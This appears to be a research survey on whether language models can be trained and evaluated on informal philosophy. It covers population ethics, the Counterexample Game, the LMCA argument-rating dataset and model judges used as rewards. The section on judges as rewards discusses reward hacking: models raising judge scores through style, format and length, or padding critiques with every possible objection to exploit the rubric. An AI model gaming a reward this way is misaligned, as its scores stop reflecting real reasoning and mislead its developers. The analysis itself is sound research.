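No one appears to have published an experiment in which a model is trained on formal philosophy and then tested on informal philosophy. Deveci and colleagues come closest, but they trained on abstract symbols and tested on questions with set answers.

A useful experiment would give four copies of one open model the same amount of training. One copy would practise formal philosophy: proofs, countermodels, decision-theory calculations and anthropic probabilities. A second would practise mathematics. A third would receive the formal philosophy problems with random rewards, because random rewards produced most of the improvement from reinforcement learning in *VeriLogic*. A fourth would train on open-ended philosophical questions with a reward model.

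The test should use recent or unpublished arguments, since models can reconstruct famous ones from memory. Each copy would have to find an unstated premise, raise the best objection to a position, and respond to questions that contain a false assumption. Philosophers would compare the answers in pairs without knowing which copy wrote them. They would also count the different good objections each copy produced in 16 attempts, to see whether its range of ideas had narrowed.

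If the copy trained on formal philosophy did better than the one trained on mathematics, the philosophical content of the problems would have mattered. If both improved equally, formal philosophy would be just another source of reasoning practice. If the copy given random rewards did as well as either, the gain would have come from something other than learning to reason correctly.

The main requirement would be the philosophers' time. If the training makes graders prefer a model's answers 55% of the time instead of 50%, detecting the difference reliably takes about 780 independent comparisons. Cooper and colleagues' raters needed 5 to 15 minutes to assess one short critique. If each comparison took as long, comparing just two of the copies would take 65 to 195 hours.

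## Premises, concepts and the quality of arguments

After a program has confirmed that an argument is valid and its premises are consistent, people still have to decide whether to accept the premises. To do that, they often have to work out what a word in a premise means, or weigh arguments that nobody can write as a proof.

### Four claims that can't all be true

Population ethics is the study of how good it would be for different numbers of people to exist at different levels of welfare. *In Defence of Repugnance* (Huemer 2008) compares three possible worlds. A life at welfare level 0 is neutral, and any life above that is worth living.

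| World | Who lives there | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million people at 100 | 100 million | 100 |
| A+ | The same 1 million at 101, and 99 million others at 1 | 200 million | 2 |
| Z | The same 100 million people as in A+, all at 3 | 300 million | 3 |

He ranks them using three principles:

- **Benign addition:** a world is better if everyone already in it gains and it also has extra people whose lives are worth living.
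- **Non-anti-egalitarianism:** of two worlds with the same people, the one with a higher total, a higher average and a more equal distribution of welfare is better.
- **Transitivity:** if one world is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third.

By the first principle, A+ is better than A. By the second, Z is better than A+. So by the third, Z is better than A. Similar examples show that for any number of very happy people, some larger number of people with lives barely worth living would be better. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who discovered an argument of this kind, called this the repugnant conclusion. Most philosophers reject it.

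A program can easily prove that the three principles contradict the claim that Z is not better than A. It can also show that any three of these four claims are consistent, by finding a way of comparing the worlds that fits them:

| Claim given up | Comparison of the worlds | Rule behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Z is not better than A | Z, then A+, then A | Higher total welfare is better |
| Benign addition | A, then Z, then A+ | Higher average welfare is better |
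| Non-anti-egalitarianism | A+, then A, then Z | The world with the happiest single person is better |
| Transitivity | A beats Z, Z beats A+, A+ beats A | No single scale |

A reward for consistency would give all four positions the same score, but philosophers take some of them much more seriously than others. Almost nobody thinks that only the happiest person's welfare matters.

According to Huemer, opponents of the repugnant conclusion most often reject benign addition. He replies that everyone would prefer A+ out of self-interest, because the original million people each gain a point and the others would rather have a life at level 1 than no life. A+ is still preferred by everyone who counts if, as some philosophers hold, the interests of people who would otherwise never exist don't count, since that leaves only the original million.

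He also argues for transitivity. Suppose four unrelated goods form a circle, so that P is better than Q, Q than R, R than S, and S than P. Having P and R should be better than having Q and S, because P is better than Q and R is better than S. But having Q and S should also be better than having P and R, because Q is better than R and S is better than P. A program could check this argument too, but the argument relies on two further premises. The first is that combining better goods gives a better combination if the goods are unrelated. The second is that two things can't each be better than the other. Anyone who doubts transitivity can ask why they should accept the first premise.

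Huemer therefore proposes ways to tell which intuition to give up. An intuition is more suspect if it conflicts with other firm and widely shared ones, if several independent arguments count against it, or if some bias would explain it. He thinks all three apply to the intuition against Z. People may picture themselves living in each world and choose the one they would enjoy more, and they can't really imagine the difference between a million lives and a billion. He says none of these tests is decisive, and applying them takes the same kind of judgement as the original dispute.

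### What proof assistants have added

Parent and Benzmüller (2023), in *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*, formalised Parfit's version of the paradox in Isabelle. In this version, A+ is no worse than A, Z is better than A+, and A is better than Z. These claims conflict if "better than" is transitive, and a few philosophers have responded by rejecting transitivity. Parent and Benzmüller tested whether weakening it would be enough to avoid the contradiction. The claims are consistent under acyclicity, which forbids only cycles in which each world is strictly better than the next, because A+ is not strictly better than A. They are still inconsistent under the interval order condition, which allows for differences too small to notice.

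Acyclicity helps less with Huemer's version, in which A+ is strictly better than A, because adding that A is better than Z creates a cycle. Someone who accepts his first two principles and acyclicity can deny that Z is better than A, but can't say that A is better than Z, as most people who find the conclusion repugnant want to.

Parent and Benzmüller also found that, on one standard definition of "best", full transitivity produces a contradiction only if the number of possible worlds is finite. This is a real discovery about the formal argument, but people's horror at world Z doesn't depend on how many possible worlds there are. Parent and Benzmüller leave it to philosophers to decide whether their formalisation makes the repugnant conclusion more or less attractive.

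Isabelle has also checked impossibility theorems about voting. *Social Choice Theory in HOL* proves Kenneth Arrow's theorem about rules that combine individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. If the group prefers X to Y whenever everyone does, and its ranking of X and Y depends only on how individuals rank those two, then one person's preferences always prevail. The formal proof fills in details and cases missing from the informal proofs it follows, but people who want to avoid giving one person this power still have to choose which condition to drop.

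Other results in population ethics show how a proof can move a dispute to a new premise. Most impossibility theorems assume that an acceptable theory must avoid the repugnant conclusion. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, derives an impossibility theorem from weaker conditions. *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* includes a principle that enough extra people can always make up for a small drop in welfare. Each step seems reasonable, but if finitely many of them lead from an excellent life to a barely good one, together they lead to the repugnant conclusion.

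*The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology* points out that all six of Arrhenius's theorems assume that finitely many small steps are enough to get from very good lives to very bad ones. Lexical views deny this. They hold, for example, that no amount of an oyster's mild pleasure could be worth as much as the composer Haydn's life. In *Totalism Without Repugnance*, Nebel uses a lexical view to avoid the repugnant conclusion while keeping the principle that a greater sum of welfare is better. But the first paper also reworks the theorems so that they apply to lexical views. Spears and Budolfson argue in *Repugnant conclusions* that every candidate ranking of populations implies some version of the repugnant conclusion. If so, a theory can't be rejected just for implying a version of it.

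There is little evidence about how well language models make such choices. Kierans and colleagues note that most tests of moral reasoning measure what a model values, and far fewer measure whether it can apply a principle to a case. A model could do well on both kinds of test and still have no good reason for giving up one of Huemer's four claims rather than another.

### The Counterexample Game

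Philosophers often test a proposed definition by looking for a case it gets wrong. In Plato's *Republic*, Cephalus suggests that justice is paying back what one owes. Socrates objects that it would be wrong to return a weapon to a friend who has gone mad since lending it. A philosopher who accepts the counterexample can revise the definition, and someone else can then look for a counterexample to the new one.

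In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models test and revise definitions of 20 concepts, including friend, weed, lying and forgiving. Drucker, a philosopher, wrote a simple definition of each. One instance of a model described a case the definition would get wrong, another revised the definition, and the process repeated. In one set of runs, Claude Opus 4.5 carried out every step for 10 rounds. In another, three models from different companies took turns at random for 50 rounds.

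One early definition of a game was an activity done for fun. The counterexample was a stressed professional poker player who doesn't enjoy playing. Once someone has written the definition and the example as formulas, a program could check that the definition excludes his poker playing. It couldn't check that poker is still a game when he plays it, and the example is a counterexample only if it is.

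Five people with philosophical training, including Drucker and Mahowald, judged 60 of Opus's counterexamples. They accepted 32% on average, while Opus accepted 60%. Everyone accepted the poker player. In a later case, children play make-believe with no fixed rules. Opus counted this as a game and appealed to developmental psychologists and game theorists, but four of the five people didn't think it was one.

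The human raters also disagreed with one another. In one proposed counterexample, a mother tells her child, "You left the milk out again." Three raters thought this showed that one can say someone did something wrong without accusing them. Another thought it was an accusation, and the fifth thought the definition was ambiguous. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between pairs of raters ranged from 0.10 to 0.38, and agreement between Opus and each rater ranged from 0.23 to 0.46. So Opus distinguished better counterexamples from worse ones about as well as the raters did, but it accepted far too many of them.

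That would matter if Opus's verdict were the reward. Comparing Opus's verdict with each of the five raters' verdicts on each counterexample gives 300 comparisons. Opus accepted the counterexample in 180 of them, and the rater rejected it in 96 of those. More than half of the reward for a "valid" counterexample would therefore go to cases that a typical rater didn't accept.

In the 50-round runs, the definitions' accuracy, as rated by Opus, stopped improving after the second round, but their average length grew from 11 words to 95. They turned into lists of special cases. The share of counterexamples that Opus considered valid fell from 48% to 9%, so most of the later repairs responded to problems that didn't exist. Showing the models all the earlier rounds made no difference.

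The definitions' accuracy ratings stayed flat, which suggests that valid counterexamples did not become rarer because the definitions were nearly perfect. But those ratings may be unreliable, because they come from the same model that accepted too many counterexamples. Two of the three models in the long runs were also well behind the best models of 2026, and nobody has tested how people would do over 50 quick rounds. Philosophers do seem to have improved their accounts of some concepts, such as causation, but this took decades.

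Some concepts may have no short definition. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that games have no single feature in common, only overlapping similarities, like members of a family, but Bernard Suits later defended a definition. In Opus's definitions of an expert, the requirement to understand principles, not just know facts, appeared and disappeared about four times in each run. This might be a weakness of the model, or the concept might not have a fixed boundary.

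### Rating an argument without settling the question

Cooper and colleagues start from the idea that people can judge arguments about a philosophical question more easily than they can answer it. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most welfare, and Bob objects that the theory has trouble with infinite amounts of welfare. Whether or not we are utilitarians, we can agree that the objection is reasonable if Alice hasn't addressed the problem, and nearly irrelevant if she said she was considering only finite cases.

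Their collection, LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), contains 560 short texts defending a position and 1,461 arguments against them, with 2,140 expert ratings. The topics include ethics, decision theory, philosophy of mind, politics and AI safety. One of the positions is that moral conclusions can follow from purely factual premises:

- One of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
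- All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
- So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The argument is valid, and a proof assistant would accept it. According to one critique in the collection, it fails because the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1. The first premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, so one can accept it without accepting any moral claim. According to another critique, the problem is the second premise, which implies that whenever Aunt Dahlia believes someone ought to do something, they ought to do it. The experts rated that one between 0.95 and 1. Claude Opus 4 gave the first critique 0.9. It identified the premise as only describing a belief, but still counted the "ought" inside the belief as a fatal flaw.

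The rubric has seven parts. Centrality measures how much the position would be weakened if the claims under attack were false, and strength measures how far the critique succeeds against those claims. Suppose someone argues that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true and that either would make Z true, so Z has a 75% chance. Refuting X lowers that chance to 50%, a third less, so an attack on X has a centrality of about 1/3. The other parts are correctness, clarity, irrelevant material, whether the critique sticks to one issue, and an overall rating. For the overall rating, raters start with strength multiplied by centrality and adjust for the critique's other qualities.

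In a test of agreement, four to six people rated 52 critiques separately and then discussed them for seven or eight hours. They were told to change a rating only because of the arguments, not because others disagreed. Most of the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less. In one case, the raters largely agreed on a critique's strength despite holding opposite views on whether its conclusion was correct. That is good evidence for the basic idea, although the raters were colleagues or acquaintances who may share a style of philosophy.

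Three disagreements remained large. One was about a critique of the position that poverty doesn't restrict freedom because only interference by other people can. The critique was that this position oddly implies that someone whose government removed their legs at birth is unfree to walk, but someone born without legs is not. Emery Cooper gave the critique 0.35 overall, while three others gave it 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. They disagreed about how compelling the example was, and people's reactions to such examples are often connected to what they think of the conclusion.

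### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

Epoch AI says that a model's LMCA score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100. Because the experts' ratings are somewhat noisy, even an ideal judge would score only about 85. Some errors also don't affect the score, such as rating every critique 0.2 too high.

The Conceptual Reasoning Index combines LMCA, which has a weight of 60%, with the consistency test ACCoRD and the decision-theory questions in DTBench, which have 20% each. Cooper and colleagues estimate that a model could reach 100 on the other two, so the ceiling for the index is about

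0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

In August 2026 Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1 points. Claude Fable 5 did better than Opus 5 on many other tests but not on this one. The best scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that models would start approaching the LMCA ceiling in about a year.

The index mixes judgement with skills that a program can check. Training on consistency and decision theory could raise a model's score by up to 40 points without making it any better at judging arguments. The LMCA score alone is more informative about progress on the part of philosophy that programs can't check.

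Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments, so a high LMCA score mostly means agreeing with one careful researcher. In 2025, three other experts' ratings had average errors of 0.14 to 0.16 measured against hers, compared with about 0.21 for GPT-5, the best model at the time. The scores therefore don't just measure her personal taste. But if she tends to undervalue some type of argument, a model could lose points for rating it correctly.

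### Expert ratings and model judges as rewards

Ratings like these could reward a model for skills that no proof assistant can check, such as finding the weakest premise or explaining why a familiar objection fails. They also provide a signal when eight arguments are all valid, because a rater can still rank them, while a proof checker would pass them all.

Experts can't rate answers at the scale training requires. Suppose a small run uses 1,000 questions and eight answers to each. Rating them all would take 670 to 2,000 hours at 5 to 15 minutes per answer, and the ratings would be useless for the next run because the model would write new answers. Developers would have to train another model to imitate the experts.

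*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026) describes a first attempt with a 27-billion-parameter model, Qwen 3.6. The model read a position and a critique and immediately gave a rating from 0 to 9. To calculate its error, the researchers compared critiques of the same position in pairs. If the model put a pair in the wrong order, the error was the gap between the expert's two ratings; otherwise it was zero. They averaged the errors over the pairs for each position, and then over the positions. Training on a few hundred expert ratings closed about half the gap between the model and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In one test, longer training cut the error from 0.111 to 0.053.

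Most of the improvement came from learning to recognise bad critiques. Among critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower, the untrained model rated 29% of the model-written ones and 10% of the human-written ones at 0.9 or higher. After training, it rated none of them that highly. The improvement remained after the researchers had the critiques reworded, so it didn't depend only on the original phrasing. This is some evidence that the model hadn't just learned to distrust the way language models write.

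Judging existing critiques is easier than judging ones written to score well with the judge, and the researchers expect reward hacking to be a major challenge. AI Paper Delta's summary of *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* describes models that learned to raise their scores from a judge by changing their style, format and length instead of reasoning better.

The rubric itself can be gamed. By design, adding bad arguments to a critique doesn't lower the product of its strength and centrality, so a critique with one good point and nine mistaken ones can score as well on that measure as the good point alone. If that product were the reward, a model would do best to list every objection it could think of. The ratings for correctness and for sticking to one issue discourage this, but only if the judge can spot the mistakes.

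A model judge will usually give eight equally good essays slightly different scores. The group-relative update magnifies these differences, so training would reinforce whatever trivial features caused them.

Training could also push a model towards the judge's opinions. Suppose the critique about legs and freedom belongs to a group whose average rating is 0.5. Cooper's rating of 0.35 would make the model less likely to write such a critique, while any of the other three ratings would make it more likely. Over thousands of examples, this could change the model's views on freedom without anyone arguing for the change, much as playing against copies of itself changed Kimi's answers about decision theory.

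Cooper and colleagues reply that rating arguments depends much less on one's opinions than rating conclusions does. Their discussions support this, since most of their disagreements were about how to interpret a text, and they could usually resolve these by talking. They accept that raters cannot always set their opinions aside. For example, if a position rests on the claim that one should take one box in Newcomb's problem, and a critique simply denies it, a rater can hardly avoid taking a side.

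Developers could reduce the risk by using raters who disagree with one another and rewarding a critique only when people on both sides think it is good. They could also reward strong arguments for opposing positions equally. For example, a model could write the best case for giving up each of Huemer's four claims, and raters could score each case against other cases for giving up the same claim. The model would then get no reward for preferring one answer, but it would also not be trained to decide between them.

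### Could more of philosophy become formal?

Another approach is to make more of philosophy checkable. Ruthenis (2024), in *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, argues that philosophy lacks precise definitions of its goals, and that such definitions would let us tell whether an attempt had succeeded. He proposes that philosophy finds new ontologies, or ways of dividing up reality, that let people study the parts separately. When this works, it often creates a new field, and the questions stop being philosophical.

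There are precedents in probability and logic, which were once matters for informal argument, and in Arrow's work, which turned a vague question about fair voting into one that Isabelle can check. If Ruthenis is right, one could reward a model for proposing concepts that make a confusing subject easier to study. One could measure the improvement by how well people or programs then make predictions about each part of the subject.

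Software already formalises some informal debates. In *ABDA-NL* (2026), a language model translates a user's facts and rules into a formal language, and a program works out which arguments survive the objections to them. A language model also checks the translation and warns the user if it seems wrong, but the user decides whether to accept it.

So far, adding formal rules of this kind has improved judgements only slightly. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) describes a method in which models write arguments for and against an answer and estimate how strong each argument is, and a program combines the estimates. Across six sets of questions, the method chose the right answer 78.4% of the time, compared with 77.0% for a model that scored the answers directly. The method helped most when that model was unsure. Even if the program calculates correctly, its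 result depends on the estimates of strength, which are the kind of judgement that LMCA tests.

Ruthenis's proposal also faces the problem that the models failed to solve in the Counterexample Game. The essay *Conceptual Engineering* argues that it is a mistake to expect concepts to have necessary and sufficient conditions. If that is true of games, it may well be true of philosophy and wisdom. People can still choose a definition because it is useful, but then they have to agree on what it should be useful for.

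His measure would also fit some parts of philosophy better than others. A new way of dividing up the mind might lead to better predictions about behaviour, which would show that it was worth having. But we couldn't use predictions to find out whether Z is better than A. A new concept of welfare might remove the conflict between Huemer's claims, as Nebel's does, but philosophers would still have to argue about whether it was the right one.
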